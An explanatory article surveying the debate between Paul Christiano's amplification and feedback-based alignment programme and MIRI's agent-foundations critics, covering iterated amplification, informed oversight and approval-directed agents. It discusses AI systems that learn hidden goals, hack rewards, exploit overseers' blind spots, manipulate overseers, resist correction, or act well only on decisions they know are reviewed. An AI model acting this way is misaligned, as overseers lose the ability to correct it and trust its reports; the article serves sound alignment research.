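# Agent-foundations objections to aligning AI by online feedback and amplification, and the replies

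## What feedback-based alignment is, and who disputes it

Feedback-based alignment is a family of methods for making artificial intelligence (AI) systems serve human purposes. A person, often with help from other AI systems, judges what a system does, and developers use those judgements to adjust it. During the 2010s the computer scientist Paul Christiano worked out a version meant to keep working for AI more capable than any human. The person judging, called the overseer, would keep giving feedback for as long as the system was in use, with enough AI help to remain at least as capable as the system. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and others who share their outlook doubt that this can work. They work in a tradition called agent foundations, whose researchers seek a principled theory of goals, reasoning and agency before,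 or instead of, aligning trained systems.

"Alignment" has more than one meaning in this dispute. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave a narrow definition, under which an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its users want. An aligned system in this sense can still be clumsy or ignorant. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues asked instead for agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. A system that behaves well throughout its training while aiming at something else meets the second definition during training, but not the first. Much of the dispute is over whether feedback on behaviour can rule out such a system.

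### The steering problem

Christiano described the underlying difficulty in a 2014 document, which he later abridged as *The Steering Problem*. He imagines that AI research has succeeded and a programmer has black boxes that each perform some mental task as well as a particular human, Hugh. One box assigns probabilities to statements and never does predictably worse than Hugh would. Another learns from labeled examples how to label new ones, and a third chooses actions to collect rewards. Christiano asks whether the programmer can combine them into a program "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities".

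Christiano proposed a substitution test to make "as useful" precise. The program passes if, in every project that would employ Hugh, the managers could use the program in his place without needing much more time, computation or human labour, and without significant new side effects. "Well-motivated" means roughly that Hugh wants the project to succeed. Christiano also wanted solutions to keep working when the boxes become far better than Hugh, though he admitted that this is harder to state because there is then no human benchmark.

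His example is an AI that runs an academic conference. Its owners could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good, but they would probably fail because their requirements are so many and so varied. They could have the AI copy successful organizers, but it would never do better than those organizers, and would probably do worse unless somebody also explained which parts of their work matter and why. Or the owners could tell it to maximize their satisfaction with the event, but the result would then depend on how they measure satisfaction. Evaluating the conference thoroughly would add greatly to its cost, while a superficial evaluation would lead the AI to optimize for superficial metrics.

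More computing power does not remove the difficulty. Christiano imagines a box that can run any algorithm in a single step. In a sense the box matches Hugh at every precisely stated task, but it is still not clear how to use it to get a program as useful as Hugh, because nobody can state precisely what makes a program useful. He worried about the resulting imbalance. Growth is easy to measure, so programmers could probably use the boxes to build autonomous corporations that maximize it very effectively. Such corporations could displace their conventional competitors and be hard to remove even once they served no one's interests.

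In the forum note *The steering problem*, Christiano introduced the problem of that name and said that it leaves out a risk. Whoever builds the human-level abilities may introduce unwanted goal-directed behaviour, by accident or because that is the easiest way to get the abilities. The thought experiment starts with finished boxes that do only what their specifications promise. Real abilities come from training, so Christiano's later proposals deal with how to train a system from the ground up.

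### Learning from a signal

Programmers train a modern AI system instead of writing out the rules that turn its inputs into outputs. They start with a large mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, run it on examples, compare the results with what they wanted, and shift the numbers slightly to improve the results. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The training signal is the information that determines the shifts, which can be a correct label, a demonstration to match, or a score.

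In imitation learning, developers record what a person did in some situation and adjust the system until its output resembles the person's. Reinforcement learning does not require a demonstration. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In the usual formal version, the goal is to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The reward can come from the rules of a game or from a person's opinion of what the system did.

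People cannot rate millions of attempts, so developers commonly train a reward model to predict how people would score a piece of behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes training this model on feedback from users, then using it to supply rewards to the agent while the agent practises. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The conference example shows the trade-off between imitation and training on reward. A system that imitates can do no better than the people it copies. Training on reward removes that limit, but performance is then judged by whatever the evaluation measures.

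Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital, discusses a hard case of generalization, which is how a trained system behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Suppose developers train a system on pairs of questions and answers, then want to use it on questions nobody can answer. Many rules fit the training pairs equally well, including giving the correct answer and giving the answer that the people who wrote the training data would have given. These two rules differ only where those people are mistaken or ignorant, and the developers have no reliable training pairs for such questions. They also can't test which rule the system learned, because any test that distinguished the two would also provide training data. Christiano was "somewhat skeptical" of proposals that depend on the system learning the right rule anyway. He thought feedback could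 be sparse, since a classifier may process billions of images and receive the correct label for only a few thousand, but he regarded needing less feedback as quite different from needing none.

This is one reason for his interest in online learning. In the more familiar arrangement, called batch learning, developers train a system once and then deploy it. Learning theory guarantees that, given enough training data, such a system will on average do almost as well as the best fixed strategy in a comparison class, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. The class might be every strategy that a living human could carry out. Christiano considered a guarantee with this condition close to useless in practice, because the data a system meets after training normally come from a different distribution.

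An online learner acts, gets feedback and updates throughout its use, and theorists judge it by its total performance over the whole sequence of cases. For any sequence, wherever the cases come from, the learner's total is guaranteed to come close to that of the best fixed strategy in the class. The gap between the two totals is called regret. A spam filter that is trained only once gets worse as spammers change their wording, while one that updates on every user correction lets some of the new messages through and then catches up. The early misses that come with this method matter little in a mailbox, but the two sides disagree, among other things, about whether they would matter little in the control of a very capable AI.

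### The parties

Christiano ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped invent RLHF, and later headed AI safety at the United States government's AI Safety Institute. According to *Paul Christiano*, an interview of 16 November (Patel 2026), he now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has recently joined OpenAI's board. His best-known proposal is iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to copies of the current AI, and the answers are used to train the next one. Geoffrey Irving developed a related method, debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Irving has worked at several AI companies and at the British government's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution. Leike, who worked on reward modelling at Google DeepMind,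 belongs to the same group. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for all such methods of helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The central figures on the other side are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, Nate Soares, who was its executive director when the argument took shape, and the mathematician Benya Fallenstein. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gave much of its attention to "highly reliable agent designs", systems whose designers would know in advance that they reason well even in unforeseen situations. In *MIRI update and fundraising case*, Soares described the institute's researchers as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless the field developed paradigms with more theory behind them than present-day machine learning has. MIRI's view has since hardened. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote for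 MIRI that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. John Wentworth, who works outside MIRI on how agents form concepts of the world, joined the discussion later and shares many of MIRI's doubts.

Jessica Taylor and Wei Dai do not fit either camp. Taylor worked at MIRI, but on learning systems. With Yudkowsky and two others, she wrote *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), which surveys eight research areas and covers, among other problems, how to keep a system's behaviour acceptable when its objective does not quite match what its designers intended. She found the intuitions of both sides partly persuasive and remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's programme. Dai, a programmer known for his early work on digital money, thinks both sides are too hopeful. He doubts that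 people will resolve the philosophical questions that aligned AI would face, or that aligned AI can be competitive, meaning that it costs little more and performs little worse than unaligned AI built with the same techniques.

The camps also overlapped. The *MIRI February 2017 Newsletter*, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, announced Leike as a new MIRI research advisor while he was at DeepMind. Evan Hubinger was on MIRI's staff when he compared iterated amplification with its rivals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), and he thanked Christiano and several MIRI colleagues for comments.

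### The exchange from 2014 to 2026

Christiano set out his position in a long series of blog posts between 2014 and 2017. One of them, *Approval directed agents*, looks for an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. MIRI followed the posts closely, and its February 2016 newsletter pointed readers to one on learning and logic. Yudkowsky was already objecting. In a comment under another post, on Arbital, Christiano recorded Yudkowsky's complaint that the post was too optimistic about robustness. By 16 February 2017, when MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* came out, Taylor had published a post mapping the disagreement and then another on the motives behind MIRI's research. On 16 March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote the most detailed single critique, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI's blog published on 19 May with Christiano's replies between the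 paragraphs. Yudkowsky and Soares then took part in a longer series of discussions with Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, which ended on 28 February 2022. In August 2026 Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), posted on 14 November, Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected the alignment of superhuman AI to be beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

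### The objections, and why they matter now

The critics make three main objections. First, an overseer cannot reliably judge work beyond its own ability, so feedback comes to reward what looks good to the overseer. Second, a model that scores well in training may have learned an unintended goal that happened to produce high scores there but will lead to different behavior later. Third, hard thinking does not divide into small pieces that separate workers can each understand, so a large group of trustworthy workers may carry out a plan that none of them could check.

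Christiano takes all three objections seriously. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he named versions of the first two as separate sources of concern. He put the odds that there is a non-trivial alignment problem at about two to one, but warned that his numbers were "very made up". In his replies to MIRI's critique, he accepted most of Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties but disagreed with the conclusion. He expected the same difficulties to trouble any other approach, including agent foundations, and thought that trying to solve them directly had not yet had a fair trial. He regarded the third objection as a disagreement about whether mental work can be decomposed, which he hoped to settle by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky predicted different results and testing them.

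The question now matters in practice because the leading AI models of 2026 get much of their behaviour from training on feedback. Some of this feedback comes from people, and much of it comes from automated graders, including other models. A well-known failure is the reward hack, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. According to Patel, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under human control.

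## The case for training with continuing oversight and amplification

Christiano's case starts from tasks that nobody can yet train an AI to do well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. But one person cannot design economic policy or manage the security of a large computer network, and cannot take in enough information to judge an AI that does. People might eventually judge the results, for example from several years of economic growth, but a system that waited years for each piece of feedback would learn very slowly.

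Developers in this position usually resort to a short-term measure such as user satisfaction, which can cause the same problem as the superficial evaluation in the conference example. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's scheme, Ajeya Cotra described the trade-off between imitation and reward as one between narrow and broad training. Broad training rewards an AI for the eventual consequences of its actions. Narrow training has the AI imitate a person, or rewards each choice according to how reasonable it looks to that person. Narrow training reduces the risk without eliminating it, but it keeps the AI near human ability. Christiano aimed to reach superhuman ability through a series of narrow steps.

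### Amplification and distillation

The procedure starts with a person, H, and a weak model, A₀. H receives a question that H would find hard to answer alone and writes a subquestion that would help. A copy of A₀ answers it. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion for another copy. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H gives a final answer. Cotra calls the whole arrangement of H, the copies, and any other aids such as notes Amplify(H, A₀). This arrangement is slow and expensive, but its answers should be better than those of a single copy.

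Next comes distillation. Developers train a new model, A₁, to reproduce quickly what the slow arrangement produced. H then works with copies of A₁, and the developers train A₂ on the results of Amplify(H, A₁). In general,

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

H stays the same person, and only the assistants improve. If A₀ contributes nothing and H always consults two copies, then Aₙ stands in for a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 people, each answering one question with the help of the two below. After twenty rounds, the tree would have just over a million people.

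Proponents differ over how to distill. In what Hubinger calls imitative amplification, the model learns to copy the amplified system's answers. He adds intermittent oversight, in which the amplified system inspects the model during training. Christiano told AI Impacts that he normally pictured the model learning to do well on a reward that the overseer defines. Training on a reward can favour outputs that fool the overseer, so this version depends more on the overseer's ability to detect them.

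Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search procedure amplifies the network by using those suggestions to explore many possible continuations and settle on a better move. DeepMind then distilled the search by training the network to predict the search's choice directly, and repeated the cycle with the improved network.

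Unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won, iterated amplification has no outside standard to keep the process on course. Christiano and colleagues explain that the goal is instead implicit in how H divides up questions and combines the answers. Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. A copy of the model working on usefulness could then ask which routes and groups of riders each design serves badly. Somebody must also decide how to weigh a delay today against a saving in twenty years, and which risks are acceptable. The hope is that the model learns to make these value judgements as it learns to plan transit.

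H and the copies must do better together than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is easier than it sounds, because organizations of people already outperform individuals in many fields and the copies have several advantages over employees. They can work one after another, so they can handle tasks that can't be done in parallel. They are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, which removes office politics and conflicting incentives. The teamwork can also be very inefficient, because even if ten copies do only ten per cent better than one, the next model can still learn from their answers.

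### Two rounds of a small example

The simplest task in the 2018 experiments shows how ability builds up. It uses permutations, which are rules that rearrange a set of things. For example, a rule σ on the numbers 1 to 8 might send 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The task is to find where a number ends up after several applications of the rule, so σ⁴(1) is the result of applying σ four times, starting at 1. H can look up any single application and knows one method for the rest, which is to apply the rule 2k times by applying it k times, then k more times to the result.

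In the first round, A₀ answers at random. To find σ²(1), H looks up σ(1) = 5 and σ(5) = 2 and answers 2 without help. To find σ⁴(1), H asks A₀ for σ²(1), gets a random number back, and cannot give a useful answer. The developers train A₁ on many such exchanges involving many different permutations. A₁ learns to answer questions about two applications of σ in a single step, but nothing useful about four applications.

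In the second round, H receives the question σ⁴(1) again. One copy of A₁ returns 2 for σ²(1), and another returns 3 for σ²(2). H answers 3, which is correct because the rule takes 1 to 5, then to 2, 8 and 3. After training on enough of these answers, A₂ can do four applications in one step, and in the third round H can use it to answer questions about eight applications. An odd number of applications takes one more lookup. Five rounds are enough for any number of applications up to 63, although H never does more than combine two answers and sometimes look up a third.

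Errors also pass up from one level to the next. If A₁ is right 95 per cent of the time and H needs two correct answers from it, the combined answer will be right only about 90 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a slight loss of accuracy of this kind at each level. In their experiments the levels overlapped instead of running in separate rounds, so the model kept improving at the easy questions while it learned the harder ones.

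They tried the method on five such tasks, including finding the shortest route through a network, with a short program in H's place. They also trained a second model to predict how H would split questions and combine answers, so they could consult H less often. The tasks required between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, while ordinary training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples. Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, and the final model did about as well.

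The experiments answered one real doubt about the scheme by showing that a model can learn stably from a changing target that it helps to produce. They did not test whether people can break up real work in this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, because every task came with a known method for splitting it. When Christiano and Amodei announced the work for OpenAI, they called their exploration of amplification, debate and human feedback preliminary.

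### What is supposed to keep the system aligned

Cotra lists three conditions the scheme probably needs. Distillation must produce a model that acts as its overseer would have, without losing anything important that the overseer values. Amplification must not introduce harmful aims when it combines many copies of the model. And at least some people must be able to keep improving through delegation without limit, so that with enough time, memory and assistants they could solve any problem a more intelligent system could.

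Yudkowsky objected to the second condition, arguing that many trustworthy workers may together carry out a plan that none of them could check. Christiano replied on MIRI's blog that he was not relying on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble" and does not appear by magic.

An optimization pressure is any process that selects strongly among many possibilities by some criterion. Suppose H ran a thousand copies on a question and always kept the most impressive answer. Even if no copy had a bad motive, H would be selecting for persuasiveness, and a model distilled from the results would become steadily more persuasive, whether or not its answers were true. Christiano's argument requires the designers to find pressures like this and keep them out.

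The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. Developers first build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally. They then combine the agents to increase ability without adding harmful optimization, and train the next agent on the result. If both steps succeed, the new agent is as safe a starting point as the old ones, and developers can repeat the process. Christiano agreed that a group of aligned agents can still together carry out an unaligned search, in which case "we're back to square one". He therefore needed ways to increase ability without such a search.

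This reasoning also explains why Christiano could tolerate poor imitations. Yudkowsky thought the scheme's main attraction was exact imitation, since a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. He feared that this guarantee would fade quickly as the copies became less exact. Christiano agreed that perfect copies were implausible and said he was not counting on them. Imperfect imitations would make many mistakes and might not be competent enough, which he considered a further problem for amplification to handle. But he wanted a design in which a model could be much less intelligent than the person it imitates without becoming dangerous.

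He also wanted the models to learn corrigibility, which is simpler than a complete account of human values. A corrigible assistant, in his usage, tries to be helpful and keeps its user informed and in control, so the user can still correct it if it has misunderstood what they want. Christiano hoped that developers could teach this disposition more easily than values, and with more room for error. An assistant that is slightly less helpful than it should be would probably still allow correction, while an AI with slightly wrong values may have reason to resist it.

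### Informed oversight and worst-case performance

Someone has to notice harmful optimization in order to keep it out. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program for solving Rubik's Cube. A buyer can easily test whether it solves the cube, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Christiano replied that an overseer more capable than the model would examine individual outputs, with some insight into how the model had produced them. He also proposed using other techniques to look for situations in which the model might behave badly, even though it had not done so yet.

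He called the first part informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem with two agents. A strong agent B has a utility function U over possible outputs and oversees a weaker agent A. When A produces an output y, it receives the reward B(y). The aim is to choose rewards so that A does best by making a real effort to maximize U. This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict the errors in B's estimate. If A can predict them, it can get more reward by exploiting them than by doing good work.

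Being more intelligent than A does not by itself give B an efficient estimate, because A knows how it made y and B may not. In an early example, an AI asked for original art might copy an obscure picture, and a more capable judge who had never seen the picture could easily mistake the copy for original work. Christiano therefore wanted to give the overseer access to the model's internal workings. For instance, developers might train a second model that uses the same internal numbers as the first and explains what the first is doing. Whether such explanations could reveal enough is disputed.

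The second part deals with rare failures. A model can perform very well on average and still do irreparable harm once, and a bound on total regret does not by itself rule this out. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's idea of acceptable behaviour, a minimum standard that a model must meet on every input. If a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its developers can be satisfied. The standard is deliberately low, allowing a model to be wrong or unhelpful on unfamiliar inputs as long as it does nothing catastrophic.

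In 2018 Christiano thought three kinds of technique might enforce such a standard. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers add those inputs to the training data. The second system may miss failures that will eventually occur in the real world. In verification, developers try to prove mathematically that no input of a certain kind leads to catastrophe, but nobody can write a complete specification of "catastrophe". Transparency research examines the computation inside the model so that developers can see why it behaves well and when it might stop, but people may misread what they find.

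Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which the model makes a mistake, from malign failures, in which it uses its intelligence to do something harmful. He most wanted to exclude malign failures, and he saw some hope of doing so. He argued that training makes a part of a model intelligent only by exercising it, so the part responsible for a malign failure must have been doing something during training. Examining the model on its training data might therefore reveal that its good behaviour depended on some condition that would not always hold. He warned that this argument was subtle and easy to get wrong.

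Both parts of his answer assume an overseer more capable than the model under training, which amplification is meant to provide. The developers use Amplify(H, Aₙ) to oversee the training of Aₙ₊₁. This group of H and copies of Aₙ is somewhat more capable than a single copy of Aₙ, and it should also remain more capable than Aₙ₊₁ as it trains. Amplification and informed oversight depend on each other, because informed oversight requires a more capable overseer, and the overseer's assistants are trustworthy only if oversight worked in the previous round.

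### Acting on approval

Christiano also proposed approval-directed agents. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves most likely to win, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would consider good.

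The chess example also shows a drawback. Arthur takes an action only when it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well he plays. Christiano proposed making Hugh more capable by giving him AI assistants, and increasing Hugh's and Arthur's abilities together. He thought this was more practical than asking someone to specify good outcomes for the whole future, which would require an enormously intelligent overseer from the start.

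In return he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, and Hugh will probably notice before long. By contrast, an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal may have a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. Arthur's design also leaves more decisions open. If Hugh would approve of changing how Arthur reasons or appointing a better overseer, Arthur will help.

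Hugh's ratings must reflect how much worse one action is than another. Suppose Arthur is about to drive over a bridge. He thinks it has a one per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a safe detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour.

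An obvious worry is that Arthur will manipulate Hugh. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the alignment of brain-like AI, responds in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026) by distinguishing two designs. An AI that maximizes the evaluation a person will eventually give can succeed by deceiving or brainwashing that person, but an AI that consults the person's present judgement of each plan will reject a plan to brainwash them, because the person would object to it now. Byrnes compares the second design to human pride, and credits the comparison to Abram Demski. A man who admires a friend for her honesty, and takes pride in being honest himself, will not trick her into thinking he is honest, even if he is sure he could.

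Byrnes rejects amplification as a dead end, so his defence shows that approval direction does not depend on it. But he identifies two problems that he cannot solve. A working AI would consider far too many plans for a person to inspect, so developers would need a learned substitute for the person, and its judgements might differ from the person's. The substitute would also be limited to the person's knowledge, so it could not assess a plan in a field of technology that the person had never heard of. Amplification was Christiano's attempt to solve the second problem.

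A recent training method, MONA, puts part of the idea into practice. David Lindner, who helped develop it, explained on AXRP (2025) that the AI receives two rewards at each step. One mostly measures outcomes and is often zero while the AI is planning. The other reflects how sensible people judge the action to be over the long term. Training favours the action with the highest combined reward at that step, so the long-term view comes from the human judgement. Unlike Christiano's pure version, MONA keeps some reward for results.

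### A few overseen decisions

An overseer who thinks at length about every action would make an AI far too slow to be useful. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to examine only a small share of those actions. He suggested to AI Impacts that if a worker wanted only money, an employer could check randomly chosen pieces of their work and base their pay on those.

If the overseer reviews each decision with probability p and would give action a the rating r(a), the expected reward for that action is p × r(a). Whether p is one in ten or one in a million, the action with the highest rating also has the highest expected reward. This depends on the AI being unable to tell which decisions the overseer will review. If it could tell, training would reward good behaviour on those decisions and have no effect on the others.

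Sampling also allows each review to be thorough. If an AI makes one decision a second and an overseer spends eight hours reviewing one decision in every million, the overseer works about one second for every 35 seconds the AI works. Instead of choosing decisions at random, developers could do better by having the AI ask for guidance when it is unsure. In an idealized form of learning called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", the learner must either answer accurately or admit that it does not know, and there is a limit on how often it may admit this. Researchers regard KWIK as impractical for large systems, but it shows that a few answers from an overseer can in principle guide many decisions.

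Amplification increases the saving because the overseer can use AI assistants during the eight hours. If trustworthy AI already does most human intellectual work, a single review can use a great deal of labour at little cost.

### Why an aligned system has to be competitive

Christiano wanted aligned AI to be nearly as fast and capable as its rivals. He told Filan that if handing work to AI becomes by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who distrust the available systems will have no good alternative, and it might be very hard for everyone to agree not to use them. A safe design that was much slower or weaker would then protect only those who chose to use it anyway.

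Christiano called competitiveness "a key desideratum" in the AI Impacts interview and thought MIRI cared about it less. Some people at MIRI had described their aim as an AI that could be told to copy a strawberry without disturbing anything else too badly. He thought a solution to alignment should make this possible, but he also wanted the aligned AI to make strawberries as well as any other AI could.

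Distillation is central to this plan. The slow group of H and many copies works only during training, and developers deploy an ordinary learned model. Cotra therefore thought it reasonable to expect that IDA agents would cost about as much to run as conventionally trained ones. She left open how much training would cost.

The demand for competitiveness also led Christiano to want safety researchers to take whatever techniques work and turn them into equally capable aligned systems. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, so he thought they were unlikely to find a better way of building capable AI than everyone else had. If a system is competent because its training searched for a model that scores well on some measure of competence, he thought researchers should look for a version whose training searches for high scores on both competence and alignment. He saw giving up machine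 learning for a more transparent kind of AI as a last resort, and told Yudkowsky that it would mean trying to beat Google at building general AI without large-scale machine learning.

If researchers could not find an aligned version, Christiano wanted them to find out exactly why. His method was to propose the most straightforward solution, look for a reason why it and everything like it must fail, and use that reason to look for another solution. One such reason, the lack of any guarantee when new cases differ from the training cases, had led him to online learning.

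His experience with mathematical problems made him more hopeful about alignment. He told AI Impacts that if one made up algorithmic problems at random, many would be impossible. Of the rest, many could be solved with a year of effort, and many more with ten or a hundred years. Problems that are possible but extraordinarily hard seemed rare to him, at least when they could be stated cleanly. So he did not take a few failed attempts at alignment as strong evidence that it was hopeless, and he thought there was at least a one in three chance that researchers could solve the problem on paper in advance. Finding a clear obstruction would also be useful, because it would show researchers which demand to relax and give developers a strong reason to hold back together.

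The weak point in this reasoning is its condition that the problem can be stated cleanly. Christiano acknowledged that messier problems are less likely to be impossible and more likely to take a lot of work. Wei Dai expected alignment to be one of these messier problems. He thought efficient aligned systems could almost certainly exist, so nobody should expect to prove them impossible, but they might take much longer to build than unaligned ones for many unrelated reasons.

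### What Christiano conceded in 2018

Christiano called Yudkowsky's difficulties "all legitimate" and described informed oversight and worst-case reliability as hard problems that would remain even if amplification worked. Yudkowsky recalled a plan of Christiano's to train a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one would be faithful, and to expose the unfaithful ones by comparing their predictions. Christiano said he had offered this only as one possible approach and had since become quite pessimistic about it and more hopeful about verification and transparency.

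Christiano set a stricter limit than Yudkowsky on how much slower an aligned system could be than an unaligned one. Yudkowsky said that an aligned system might be of practical interest if it ran about twenty times slower, but not a million times slower. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was too much and added that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". A year later he told AI Impacts that he doubted the eventual algorithm would look anything like the pseudocode people were then writing for iterated amplification.

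None of this led him to prefer MIRI's programme. He expected agent foundations to help at least a little, but work on topics such as decision theory looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties", while his own work seemed to be making steady progress. He told Yudkowsky that a convincing argument against the possibility of either informed oversight or reliability would largely persuade him that his approach was doomed.

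## The case for working out foundations first

Christiano planned to take whatever techniques produce capable AI and find aligned versions of them. Researchers in the agent-foundations tradition object that nobody yet understands intelligent reasoning well enough to tell whether a trained system is reasoning towards the right ends. They think this understanding has to come first.

Jessica Taylor described the disagreement as a choice between two kinds of AI. "Messy" AI is whatever is found by a search process, such as a brute-force trial of many candidate programs or gradient descent, which produces today's neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to numbers. "Principled" AI follows from a theory of good reasoning, such as Bayesian probability theory, which specifies how far to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. MIRI was prepared to put messy components inside a principled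 design if the designers tightly restricted those components' abilities. If Christiano is right that people can align messy AI in general, this restriction is unnecessary.

Taylor listed the intuitions behind each programme because she thought people could agree more easily on how compelling an intuition is than on the merits of a whole research agenda. Both sides share four of these intuitions. A highly intelligent system can have a silly goal, such as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, a very capable system will tend to gather resources and deceive its operators. Maximizing almost any simple objective gives a strange result that people would hate. Patching one such failure usually leads the system to another. Soares confirmed that the intuitions she listed for the foundations side resembled some of his own.

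### Confusion inside the network

The foundations case begins with what Taylor calls cognitive reduction. When a question seems hopelessly confusing, the researcher asks what algorithm would produce the confusion. Her example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's explanation of free will. Roughly, a person making a choice must treat each action as possible while comparing them. A mind that works this way will feel free to take any of them, whether or not physics already fixes the result. Describing this procedure removes much of the puzzle. The foundations researcher Taylor describes expects other subjects that look messy to have simple principles behind them too.

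Reasoning under logical uncertainty is one of these subjects. Ordinary probability theory deals with missing evidence, such as the face of a die that nobody has looked at, but not with missing computation. For example, the definition of π settles whether its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is 7. The usual axioms give probability 1 to anything that follows from the definitions and 0 to anything that contradicts them, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would already know the digit. Someone who cannot do the calculation will sensibly put the probability at one in ten, but the axioms do not justify that number or provide a way to revise it halfway through the calculation. Every real reasoner is in this position, because nobody can work out everything that follows from what they know.

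A foundations researcher wants an explicit algorithm for such judgements. Mainstream researchers can instead train a neural network on mathematical statements with known answers and ask it about new ones. The network may predict well, but its developers will understand logical uncertainty no better than before, because whatever the network has learned is hidden in its weights. Taylor concluded that, on this view, mainstream research is an inefficient way to learn about the confusing parts of intelligence, even while its systems keep improving.

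### A reason for each move

Minimax, a method for playing games between two opponents, illustrates what a reduction could do for alignment. It gives every position *s* a value V(*s*):

- if the game is over, V(*s*) is the player's score;
- if it is the player's turn, V(*s*) is the highest value among the positions the player can move to;
- if it is the opponent's turn, V(*s*) is the lowest value among the positions the opponent can move to.

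Suppose the player can go left or right. If the player goes left, the opponent chooses between outcomes worth 9 and 2 to the player. If the player goes right, the opponent chooses between outcomes worth 5 and 4. The opponent will pick 2 on the left and 4 on the right, so a player using minimax goes right and gives up the chance of a 9.

Taylor points out that somebody could in principle have discovered this method by noticing their own thoughts during a game, such as "if I go there, she will go there". A program that approximates minimax therefore moves right for the same reason that an ideally careful person would. A trained network might also move right, either because it has learned to look ahead or because moves to the right usually won in its training games. An observer can tell which only in a position where moving right is a mistake.

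The foundations researchers hoped to do the same for intelligence in general. To design an AI that helps people, they would imagine what they would think about if they were helping a group of aliens, then write an algorithm that goes through the same steps. They could then explain why the AI does what it does. Without such an explanation, Taylor wrote, it is "pretty weird to think our AI is aligned", because the designers would need a quite different reason for their confidence, and it is hard to imagine one.

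Minimax makes this look easier than it is. A game's rules specify the legal moves and final scores, but an assistant has no table of scores for everything its user might want. Minimax is also far too slow to run in full on a game like chess, so practical programs approximate it, and their designers must ask whether the approximation still chooses moves for the same reason. Christiano also had his own account. He hoped that a more capable overseer with some view of the system's internal workings would catch harmful optimization. This account is about how people supervise the system, not the algorithm it runs, and whether it holds up is a separate question. Taylor's argument shows that developers need some grounds for trust, but it doesn't show that only a theory of intelligence can provide them.

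### Questions without quick feedback

Taylor thought the tenth intuition on her list was particularly important. It concerns what she called non-learning problems, where people would need at least about two weeks of work to score an answer. Judging what an economic policy will do over fifty years is a non-learning problem, while labelling photographs is a learning problem.

Intuition 10 is that simple rules of reasoning, learned where feedback is easy to get, can still give good answers where it is not. Her evidence is from science, where astronomers use rules that people worked out largely on nearby things to make predictions about distant galaxies from indirect observations, even though nobody can visit those galaxies to check. So there must be some way for an agent to acquire rules that generalize this far.

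Developers might find such an agent by brute-force search, generating many candidates, keeping those that do well on small tasks, and hoping they also do well on large ones. The selected agents might reason very well and still have goals nobody intended. Taylor's example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. She thought some of the programs that predict best would be reasoning agents with their own aims, and that these agents would end up controlling the method's predictions.

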